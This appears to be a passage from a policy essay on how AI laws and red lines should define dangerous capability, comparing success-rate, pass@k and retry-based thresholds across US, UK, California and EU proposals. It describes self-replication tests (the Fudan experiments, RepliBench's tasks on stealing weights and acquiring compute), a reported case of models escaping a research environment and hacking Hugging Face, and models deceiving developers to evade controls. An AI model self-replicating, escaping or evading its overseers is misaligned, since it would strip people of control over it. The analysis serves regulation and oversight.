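Legislators have used similar language. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a federal testing programme. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, whose main terms are in the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (Office of Sen. Sanders). Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

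In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Sobel has also backed a proposal described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

| Proposal | Operative words | Does it cover a system that succeeds once in fifty attempts? |
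|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill | "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" | Unclear |
| Sanders–Casar summary | "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity | Unclear |
| ControlAI draft bill | "can cause serious damage" to national security | Probably |
| UK amendment | "can autonomously compromise national security" | Probably |

The Hawley–Blumenthal wording comes closest to a task-length test, but "long stretches of time" could mean a day or a year. A system that fails 49 times out of 50 does not seem to work "effectively". But the definition requires only that the AI "can enable" a device or program to do so, and it includes AI that people can easily modify to meet the description. If a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, connecting the system to that program may be an easy modification, and the two together could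 work effectively even though the system alone does not.

The bill attaches no ban to this definition. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join the testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents", so officials would at least have to estimate a probability. An attempt to cause an incident also counts as an incident, so if a system tried to subvert its shutdown mechanism fifty times and succeeded once, testers could record fifty incidents. That count would measure the system's attempts rather than its success rate.

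The phrase "sufficient capabilities" in the Sanders–Casar summary raises a different problem, because officials cannot run repeated trials to measure how often a system would succeed at disempowering humanity. They would have to infer the answer from smaller tasks. If they used simulated network attacks, they would have to decide whether a 2% success rate was sufficient, which depends on whether the system could try again after a failure. The decision matters to developers because of the possible penalties. Cappelletti reports prison terms of up to 20 years in some cases, and the Office of Sen. Sanders describes a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

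Under the UK draft, a system exercises an ability independently if human involvement is nominal, or if people only supply resources, access or labour at the system's direction. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a European policy brief, similarly proposes five levels of autonomy that depend partly on whether the user or the system decides when and how to act. An agent at the highest level would stay there even if it failed 49 times out of 50. Both definitions concern who is in control and don't specify how well the system must perform.

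A narrower proposal is the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted by Representative George Whitesides. Any agreement between the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a developer to test an advanced system before release would have to include an evaluation of the system's "capabilities, if any" to conduct AI research autonomously. Under that wording, evaluators could hardly leave out a 2% success rate. But the bill sets no limit on those capabilities, and it would not cover developers that made no such agreement. NIST could also request estimates of how much AI had contributed to building the system without human review. These estimates would show how much a company relies on its AI, which may be more useful to regulators than a test score.

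### Red lines and self-replication

A red line is a limit that its supporters want every developer and government to respect. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, included a similar example of systems "capable of" replicating themselves without human authorisation. In June 2026, Representative Brad Sherman proposed an amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with non-binding language on research to control the "ability" of AI systems to develop self-replication and other traits.

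In the ordinary sense of "able to", a system that succeeds once in fifty attempts crosses the line. Rare success at self-replication can also have large consequences, because each new copy can make its own attempts. If a copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves np new copies on average. The population tends to grow only if np is greater than 1, which takes three attempts per copy at a 50% success rate and 51 at 2%.

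Suppose each copy of an AI makes 100 attempts to replicate itself, each with a 2% chance of success, and so leaves two copies on average. Starting from one copy, there is about an 80% chance that the copies never die out. If defenders shut each copy down after 40 attempts, the average falls to 0.8 and the copies always die out eventually. This assumes that attempts are independent and that later copies find conditions no harder than earlier ones. Even so, a red line on self-replication cannot rest on the success rate alone, because how long each copy survives matters just as much.

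In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two systems, built on openly available models from Meta and Alibaba, ten attempts each at creating a live, separate copy of themselves. Meta's model succeeded five times and Alibaba's nine times.

Pan and colleagues concluded that both systems had crossed the line. Under "able to", each crossed it with its first success. Under a 50% cutoff, the result for Meta's model would be inconclusive, because five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Alibaba's model succeeded nine times, which puts it above 50% but does not show that it exceeded 80%. Ten attempts are also too few to show that a system has not crossed the "able to" line, because a system with a 2% success rate would fail all ten about 82%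 of the time.

The main objection is that the task was too easy. The systems did not have to steal their own files from a protected server, pay for computers or hide from anyone. Anyone can download these models and start a second copy, so a system that does this by itself shows some technical skill but little ability to survive against opposition. Supporters of the red line can reply that the statement does not require systems to overcome security. Both sides have a point, because the statement doesn't specify how hard the task must be or how often a system must succeed.

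In March 2025, Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. This extended the earlier finding to more systems, but the objection that the setting was easy applies here too.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests more of the skills an AI would need to survive independently. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's files, copying the model to other machines and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were used. The institute concluded that current models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. They could rent computers from cloud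 companies and steal files behind simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

Here "able to" meant having a better than even chance of success within ten attempts. A system meets that threshold on a task if its success rate per attempt is 6.7%. The 2% system would fall short, with a pass@10 of about 18%. An evaluator who allowed 100 attempts would find it able, because its pass@100 is 87%.

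RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately, which can make a system look closer to full self-replication than it is. Suppose replication takes four stages and a system has a pass@10 of 50% on each, meaning a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If it gets up to ten tries at each stage and keeps its progress, it completes all four about 6% of the time. If any failure ends the attempt, the same system succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts.

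An event outside planned tests can show that a system is able to do something, even if no one has measured its success rate. The Office of Rep. Lieu links the proposed AI Kill Switch Act to OpenAI's disclosure that two of its most advanced models had escaped an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The account does not describe self-replication, but a red line against systems "able to" escape would apply after one such escape, however many earlier attempts had failed.

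Some campaigners avoid defining abilities. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a call by Hinton, Bengio and others to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. A capability threshold requires regulators to show that a system succeeds often enough to count, so a low success rate favors developers. A consensus requirement would instead make developers show that harm is sufficiently unlikely, which would be very hard if a system succeeded at something dangerous once in fifty attempts. The call doesn't define "superintelligence", so it does not identify the systems that would have to meet this requirement.

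### "Foreseeable" and "material" risk

Laws on advanced AI mostly address risk instead of ability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases where it evades its developer's control. The statute gives no probability for "foreseeable" or "material".

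Interface explains that in negligence law, a duty to guard against a harm usually arises if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated that type of harm. The harm does not have to be likely. A developer that had watched its model take over a simulated network once in fifty attempts would struggle to argue that a second success could not have been anticipated. Courts also consider industry standards and academic research when they judge reasonable care, so published hacking tests that count any success in 12 attempts could help establish what a careful developer should have noticed. A court might read "foreseeable" in SB 53 differently, but the word has a long history in cases about harm.

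A court interpreting "material" can consider how bad the outcome would be. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger was material depended on both its probability and its size. Judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea in American negligence law in 1947, with a formula under which a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss.

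Suppose there is a 5% chance that a capable criminal uses the 2% system to attack a power company, and a 10% chance that a successful method gets past the company's defences and causes $1 billion in damage. If the criminal can make only one attempt, the probability of that damage is 0.01% and the expected loss is $100,000. If the criminal can make 100 attempts offline and use only one that works, the probability rises to 0.43% and the expected loss to $4.3 million. The system's success rate is the same in both cases, but a developer would have good reason to spend about 43 times as much on precautions in the second. A standard of material risk can account for retries this way without a cutoff in the statute.

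Flexible wording also creates uncertainty and may reward developers who test less. A developer that sees ten failures in ten attempts can say that the harm was not foreseeable, while a rival that sees six successes in 300 attempts has evidence that it was. Interface adds that harm from autonomous agents may often be unforeseeable because their behaviour is hard to predict, which would leave some victims without a claim.

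ControlAI's draft partly addresses this problem. A court deciding whether a developer was reckless would consider what a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would have done, and whether the developer had ignored warnings or test results. It would also presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had produced a "material improvement" in certain skills, including independent hacking. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would see a meaningful increase in ability.

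That test depends on change instead of level. Suppose one model fails fifty times and its successor succeeds once in fifty attempts. Qualified evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether this change is meaningful. Some might say it is, because a task that seemed impossible can now be done with enough attempts. Others might say the two models could be equally able, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all fifty attempts about 36% of the time. A conviction for reckless development under the draft could lead to life imprisonment.

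SB 53 also gives legal weight to success rates that companies choose. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. A company that committed to a 50% success cutoff could break the law by ignoring a model that reached 50%, but probably not by ignoring one that reached 2%. A company that published no rate would have more freedom to decide case by case.

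The duty to report incidents, by contrast, applies after a single occurrence. Developers must tell the state if, outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That wording would have let a court weigh how rarely a model succeeds against how severe the harm would be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company had applied its published thresholds consistently, but they would have trouble if the company had not stated how often a model must succeed to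 reach a threshold.

The European Union's AI Act also uses "reasonably foreseeable", defining systemic risk partly by the actual or foreseeable negative effects of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do. They must also try to draw out a model's full abilities, to the degree that malicious users realistically could, and give evaluators enough computing power for repeated attempts.

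The Code lets the developer choose the success rate. But if a realistic attacker could make 100 attempts at a checkable task, a test that measured only the average success rate of single attempts would arguably fall short of the commitment. The 2% system would then matter for hacking, where the attacker can keep trying, but might not for a task that allows only one attempt. In the United States, a Senate proposal from Marsha Blackburn would apply a looser standard. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, developers would have a duty to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users", which may not cover harm to a company whose network a user attacks.

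### Numbers in the statute

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, an essay by a lawyer, argues that flexible wording is too weak for a ban, because a prohibition on AI "that could lead to human extinction" cannot take effect until it is too late, and because companies treat unclear rules as an invitation to work as close to the line as possible. It compares this with multinationals that legally avoid most of their tax. Courts can correct an error about murder or manslaughter without endangering civilisation, but an AGI ban fails if companies evade it 80% of the time.

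The essay uses arms control as its model. Nuclear agreements rely on measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile's capacity to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The essay recommends equally specific thresholds for AI, including autonomy and a "demonstrable ability to replicate, deceive, or seize resources".

Setting a threshold on an AI system's abilities is harder than the comparison with plutonium suggests, because the system's results vary, while eight kilograms of plutonium weigh the same at every inspection. The threshold therefore needs a success rate, a number of attempts and a rule for handling uncertainty. The phrase "demonstrable ability" specifies none of these. It could mean that a single recorded success is enough or that the success must be repeatable.

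A reader replied to the essay with numerical red lines, including a ban on training models expected to score above 86% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 academic subjects. The score is a kind of success rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly, but it covers short questions rather than long tasks. Leading models had already reached about 90% on the test. The reader accepted that the lines might be too strict but argued for erring on the side of caution.

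Another reader defended vague rules. The reader, who had experience close to Japan's tax authority, said its officials keep the boundary unclear and punish companies that exploit it in bad faith. The authority also publishes non-binding answers to questions from company lawyers. An AI regulator could do the same for success rates, for example by explaining how it would treat a system that succeeds once in fifty attempts. This approach depends on a professional, well-staffed agency, and the reader conceded that it brings risks of corruption and instability. Vague rules would also be hard to combine with long prison sentences, because people need to know in advance what the criminal law forbids.

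In comments on California's plans for regulating advanced AI, the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo compared numerical thresholds to speed limits (Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). A limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than 66, but governments have to set one somewhere. Arnold and Bernardo expect any AI threshold to become obsolete, and noted that the final draft of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, allowed almost no updates beyond adjusting for inflation.

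They identify three obstacles to updating. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend its powers, and agencies may lack expertise. They propose scheduled reviews, a clause stating the law's purpose, and a designated body with the money and data to make the updates. A purpose clause might state that a success-rate threshold should cover systems that materially increase the risk of a successful attack. An agency could then lower the threshold for hacking as attempts became cheaper, without also lowering it for office software.

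The review period matters because time horizons, at their recent pace, roughly triple in six months. ControlAI's draft would require ministers to review their assessment of the precautions at least every six months. It would treat numerical thresholds as evidence but not conclusive proof. SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on updating some of its definitions. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Energy Secretary could propose redefining which systems the bill covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

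A limit in hours stays meaningful longer than a limit on computing power. Better methods let developers build stronger systems with the same amount of computation, whereas a task that takes an expert 40 hours keeps roughly the same meaning. The test and the success rate do go out of date, because systems master the tasks and cheaper attempts make a given success rate more dangerous. A fixed 10% cutoff would still exempt a system that succeeds 2% of the time even if attempts became ten times cheaper.

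Arnold and Bernardo judge thresholds partly by how closely they track risk, how easily companies can predict whether they are covered, and how hard they are to evade. Thresholds based on computing power are predictable and hard to evade, while tests of ability track risk more closely. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend using computing power as an initial filter and testing the systems that pass it. This would also make success rates cheaper to measure, because regulators would need to run hundreds of attempts on only a few systems. But the filter would miss a smaller model that became dangerous through better tools or more computation when it runs.

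In the United States, the courts also affect who can update a number in a law. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, federal judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook by Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), concludes that legislators must now get definitions right in the text, where changing a few words can greatly alter a law's reach. One of its examples, a 2018 defence act, defines AI partly as a system that "performs tasks" in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. A lawyer could argue that a system "performs" a task only if it does so regularly, while a system that "can perform" it needs to do so only once. If an agency chose one reading of the statute, it could no longer expect a court to accept that choice.

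Congress can still give an agency explicit power to set a number, and several proposals do something similar. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would direct the Commerce Department to develop reporting thresholds after consulting developers and security experts, according to Capitol Releases. IFP, a think tank, recommends slowing certain kinds of automated AI research once they cross thresholds that officials would set after careful analysis. Under both proposals, officials would have to decide how often a system must succeed to meet a threshold.

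Other drafters avoid the problem by regulating companies. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that rules for companies are better than rules for particular models or uses. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally models built with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These criteria are easy to check, but they don't include success rates. The law would therefore cover a system that never succeeds if its developer were large enough, and could exclude a small company's system that always does.

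## Three legal tests compared

If a legislature wrote a success rate into one of these laws, much would depend on how it defined the rate, as two hypothetical systems show. Both face the same 100 dangerous tasks, each of which would take a human expert 40 hours. System A always completes the same 30 tasks and never completes the other 70. System B has a 10% chance of completing any given task on each attempt.

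| Measure, averaged over the 100 tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 30% | 10% |
| pass@10 | 30% | 65% |
| pass@50 | 30% | 99.5% |
| pass^10 | 30% | Practically zero |

A law with a 50% cutoff on single attempts would exempt both systems. A 20% cutoff on single attempts would cover only A, and a 50% cutoff on pass@10 would cover only B.

Which system is more dangerous depends on the user. Someone who needs one particular task done and can try 50 times has a 30% chance of getting it done with A and is almost certain to get it done with B. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it can give A the 30 tasks it can do, once they know which those are, but cannot trust B with any.

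### Any success at all

The strictest rule would cover a system that completes a listed task even once. It would cover both A and B, and evaluators would discover this quickly. If B attempted each of the 100 tasks once, its chance of failing them all would be less than 1 in 30,000. The rule also gives the earliest possible warning, and developers cannot escape it by arguing that a success was unreliable.

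No finite number of failures shows that a success rate is zero. Zhai and colleagues define a system's "capability boundary" as the tasks it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, and estimate it from 64 attempts. That estimate is unstable. On 100 maths problems, their original model and a version trained to use a search tool each solved 84, but each solved three that the other did not. The training included no maths, so luck could easily explain the difference. Under a rule that counts any success, luck could also decide whether a system was legal.

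A faulty task would do more damage. If 1% of all test tasks accepted any answer, a set of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such task, and every system tested on a set that contained one would count as dangerous.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, advise against thresholds so low that they include "anything detectable by any means available". They want developers to run sensitive tests, which developers have little reason to do if finding a rare success would bring a ban. They would treat a small increase in ability as a reason to test further. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, object that a threshold is too strict if it depends only on whether a harm is possible, not how likely it is.

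American food law has had a rule of this kind since 1958. The Delaney clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. Health secretary Arthur Flemming told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a cancer-causing substance. Officials would therefore judge only whether a substance caused cancer, and the ban would follow automatically. Under a similar AI law, evaluators could throw out lucky guesses and faulty tasks, but once they had confirmed that a success was genuine, they could not dismiss it as too rare.

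In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes. A scientific panel had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the clause allowed no exception. The ruling ended the FDA's plan to disregard lifetime risks below one in a million.

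The judges also saw that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that was toxic in another way and twice as risky. An AI law could have a similar effect if it banned a system that had succeeded once in 300 attempts, and customers moved to a rival whose developer had stopped testing after ten.

The FDA still applies the clause literally. It withdrew its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 "as a matter of law" because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, even though the mechanism does not occur in humans (FDA, 2025). An AI law with the same structure would apply to a system even if its only success came in a test unlike any real situation.

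Congress has twice allowed for small amounts. In 1962 it permitted cancer-causing drugs in animal feed if officials using approved methods would find "no residue" in the meat. The FDA interpreted "no residue" as a concentration too low to pose a significant risk. According to *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, the FDA did not have to adopt the most sensitive method available. But if its approved method found a residue, the FDA could not treat it as "no residue", even when the amount was below the agency's own safe level.

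In 1996 Congress replaced the ban on cancer-causing pesticide residues in processed food with a one-in-a-million limit on cancer risk. Turner (2011), a lawyer, considers the new standard more restrictive because it also covers raw crops, where officials could previously allow such residues.

An AI law could follow either precedent. It could prescribe the tasks and the number of attempts, and treat a system as unable if it failed them all, or it could set a minimum success rate. The dye case suggests that legislators should write the minimum into the law, because a court may not let a regulator add one later.

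Suppose the minimum success rate were 1% on any single task. One success in 100 attempts would not show whether a system met it, since the true rate could be from 0.03% to 5%. A regulator would need four successes in 100 to show with 95% confidence that the rate exceeded 1%. If developers instead had to show that the rate was below 1%, they would need 299 straight failures on each task, which would cost about $17 million for 100 tasks at the $574 per attempt used earlier. Raman and colleagues would require a larger sample whenever the confidence interval overlaps the threshold, which would happen often when successes are rare.

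A system with a 1% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Drafters who set a minimum success rate are therefore also choosing how many attempts to guard against, and they could instead state that number directly.

### Success within a fixed number of attempts

The number of attempts, k, could come from what an attacker can afford. If the attacker has a budget of M dollars, each attempt costs c and checking its result costs v, then

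k = M / (c + v)

rounded down to a whole number. The next table uses an invented budget of $5,000 and invented prices, and assumes that checking is free.

| Cost of one attempt | Affordable attempts (k) | System A, pass@k | System B, pass@k | Success rate that gives an even chance within k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 | 30% | 41% | 13% |
| $500 | 10 | 30% | 65% | 6.7% |
| $250 | 20 | 30% | 88% | 3.4% |
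| $100 | 50 | 30% | 99.5% | 1.4% |

With a 50% cutoff on pass@k, the law would exempt B while an attempt cost $1,000 and cover it once the price fell to about $714, when the criminal could afford seven attempts. The change in coverage would reflect a real increase in danger even though B had not changed, because the same criminal could now probably get the task done.

The budget is the hardest number to justify. One reference point is the cost of hiring a person instead, about $5,700 for 40 hours at the rate Kwa and colleagues used. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend judging an increase in risk against what people could do without the AI. A criminal who can't find a willing expert might pay more, so $5,700 is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

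The cost of checking results limits how many more attempts cheaper computing allows. If an expert had to spend three and a half hours checking each result, at about $500 per result, a $5,000 budget would cover at most ten attempts, even if the computing were free. Detection can lower the limit further. If defenders shut an attacker out after the second failure, the attacker gets only two attempts, whatever the budget.

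Setting a budget in the law instead of the number of attempts, k, would have two advantages. First, k would rise automatically as prices fell, which meets Arnold and Bernardo's criterion that a good threshold should stay accurate over time or be easy to update. Second, evaluators could divide the money between many short attempts and a few long ones, as a sensible attacker would. The regulator would have to use the cost of computing instead of the developer's list price, or a developer could reduce k by charging more.

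A budget would also limit the cost of testing. Attempting each of 100 tasks until one attempt succeeded or the task's $5,000 budget ran out would cost at most $500,000, whatever the price of an attempt. Evaluators could stop at the first success on each task, so with k at ten they would make about 730 attempts with A and 650 with B.

They could not safely save money by making fewer attempts and forecasting the rest. Kazdan and colleagues designed their forecasts partly for regulators, but the forecasts assume that success rates across tasks follow a particular family of curves. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n. Testing more tasks does not remove this limit, because different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can produce the same results for the first n attempts and then diverge.

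One analysis measured how uncertain estimates from few attempts can be, using public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and programming problems. With only 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible value for the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have been 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst.

Singh and Singh also show that if a share q of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts each, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. B would leave about 35% of its tasks unsolved after ten attempts, so from that figure alone, the unsolved share after 50 attempts could be anywhere from 0.5% to 35%. B's true figure is 0.5% because all its tasks are equally hard for it. A system that always solved 65 tasks and never solved the rest would stay at 35%. Counting how often each task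 succeeded narrows the range but usually does not give an exact figure. A law that sets k at 50 should therefore require 50 attempts at each task.

Falling prices cause the most trouble after a system is released. Suppose an attempt costs $500 today and the price halves every year. A $5,000 budget buys ten attempts now and 80 in three years. A system with a 1% success rate on every task would have a pass@10 of about 10% at release and a pass@80 of about 55% three years later. Its developer could withdraw it if it ran only on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Raman and colleagues recommend wider safety margins for downloadable models and to allow for attempts becoming more affordable. For downloadable models, a regulator could calculate k, the number of attempts, from the price it expects several years ahead.

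The cutoff on pass@k needs its own justification. Koessler and colleagues recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable and then using that to set limits on ability. One of their examples is a cap on how far an AI system may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Suppose the cap is one percentage point, there is a 2% chance that a criminal with the assumed budget will try a particular attack, and the criminal could not succeed without the system. Then pass@k could be as high as 50%. If the chance of someone trying were 20%, pass@k could be no higher than 5%, which with ten attempts means a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

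For the same reason, a 50% cutoff on pass@10 is too lenient on A. A's average falls below the cutoff even though A is certain to succeed on 30 tasks. If any of those tasks could cause serious harm, the cap would apply to that task and A would exceed it. Lowering the cutoff to 20% of tasks would cover both systems, but a law should require a separate test for each of the most dangerous tasks.

### Limits at two success rates

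Instead of counting repeated attempts, legislators could add a second limit at a lower success rate, such as a limit on the 10% horizon alongside the one on the 50% horizon. If both limits were 40 hours, neither hypothetical system would exceed the 50% limit, but A would clearly exceed the 10% limit. B's 10% horizon is exactly 40 hours. With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, B would succeed ten or more times only about 55% of the time, so its legal status would depend largely on chance.

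The second limit would distinguish a system that fails almost every task beyond its 50% horizon from one that still succeeds occasionally. It would also give earlier warning. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 10% horizon on the two shared-shape curves would reach 40 hours roughly 10 to 14 months before the 50% horizon did.

The value of this information depends on how much the tails of different systems vary. If every system's curve has nearly the same shape, as METR's predictive tests suggest, the second limit adds nothing, because 40 hours at 10% would cover the same systems as about three to five and a half hours at 50%. If the shapes differ, the second limit would add information, but the estimates would be poor. The curves discussed earlier put Claude Opus 4.5's 10% horizon anywhere from 16 to 206 hours, and a developer facing prosecution would choose the curve that gave 16 hours.

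A horizon also doesn't account for retrying, because it comes from averages over single attempts. It would rank A above B, although B is better for someone who can make four or more attempts at the same task.

Fixing the length and varying the success rate would avoid most of these problems. Evaluators would give every system the same 40-hour tasks. A system that completed at least 10% would have to report to the regulator and undergo further tests, and one that completed at least 50% would face the full restrictions. Koessler and colleagues note that other industries use two thresholds in a similar way. Typically, risks above the upper threshold are unacceptable, and companies must reduce those between the two as far as is practical. A and B would both fall in the middle band, which seems right because their danger depends on how people use them. At $574 an attempt, testing a system once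 on each of 100 tasks would cost about $57,000, and the same attempts would serve for both thresholds.

This version would still not flag a system that succeeds 2% of the time on tasks an attacker can easily retry. Only repeated attempts would reveal that danger.

### Different cutoffs for different dangers

A mixed rule would set a low cutoff where success can be checked and failed attempts have few consequences, and a high one where a system has to be dependable. The next table applies such a rule, with invented cutoffs, to the invented systems, treating their 100 tasks as if they belonged to each kind of danger in turn.

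| Danger | Attempts per task | Share of tasks that triggers the rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an attack on one's own copy of a program | 50 | 20% | Covered | Covered |
| Breaking into one well-guarded network | 1 | 20% | Covered | Exempt |
| Replacing a researcher without supervision | 1 | 80% | Exempt | Exempt |

The mixed rule fits the evidence better than any single cutoff. It would cover B where an attacker can repeat attempts unseen, and exempt it where a failure ends the attack. It would exempt both systems where the concern is replacing people, although A could already take over the 30 tasks it always completes. A law on replacement might therefore need to consider how many tasks a system completes dependably, as well as its average success rate.

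Severity matters as well as checkability. A plan for a biological weapon is hard to check and a failed attempt may be costly, so a rule based only on retrying would set a high cutoff. Koessler and colleagues favour larger safety margins where harm is irreversible. Raman and colleagues suggest drawing firm lines earlier for chemical and biological weapons than for hacking, because physical defences are slower and more expensive to build than software repairs. They would place the threshold for self-replication several levels before the ability itself. For dangers this severe, even a small chance of success on one attempt can justify a low cutoff.

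The most serious objection to low cutoffs is that they would cover useful tools. When results are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm to the user, rare success is valuable to honest users and dangerous in the hands of attackers. B would save its users time on any 40-hour task that takes two hours to delegate and check. The companies that used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws in their own software relied on the same ability that an attacker would want. No success-rate cutoff can separate honest users from attackers, because both use the same system for the same task.

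Less restrictive requirements can reduce the burden of covering a system. Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should trigger more risk management rather than an immediate halt. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiers of duties, separate definitions for separate purposes, and exemptions that a company could earn if, for example, months of use showed that its model had not contributed to a particular risk. Under a mixed rule, B's developer might have to report the result, protect the model from theft and verify customers who wanted to use it for hacking, while its other customers noticed no change.

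General systems can do many kinds of task, so they need separate duties for each cutoff. If crossing any one cutoff brought every restriction, only the lowest would have any effect. Duties tied to each danger work less well for downloadable models, because a developer cannot screen customers after release. For those models, a low cutoff comes close to a ban on publication, and the objection about useful tools is strongest.

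The severity of the duty should also affect how much evidence a regulator needs. If wrongly covering a system does harm C and wrongly exempting it does harm L, covering it is the better choice when the probability that it exceeds the cutoff is greater than C/(C + L). If a missed system would do 19 times as much harm as a needless reporting duty, any probability above 5% would justify the duty. A ban would require a probability above 50% if imposing it needlessly did as much harm as missing a system.

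A mixed rule would be harder to administer than a single cutoff, because someone has to decide which tasks are easy to check, and that changes over time. Proof-checking software has already made much of mathematics easy to check. If someone built an equally reliable checker for another field, a 2% success rate there could become dangerous within weeks. Developers would also have a reason to describe their tasks as hard to check. The regulator would have to review the task categories as well as the prices, and test systems together with the best checker an attacker could obtain.
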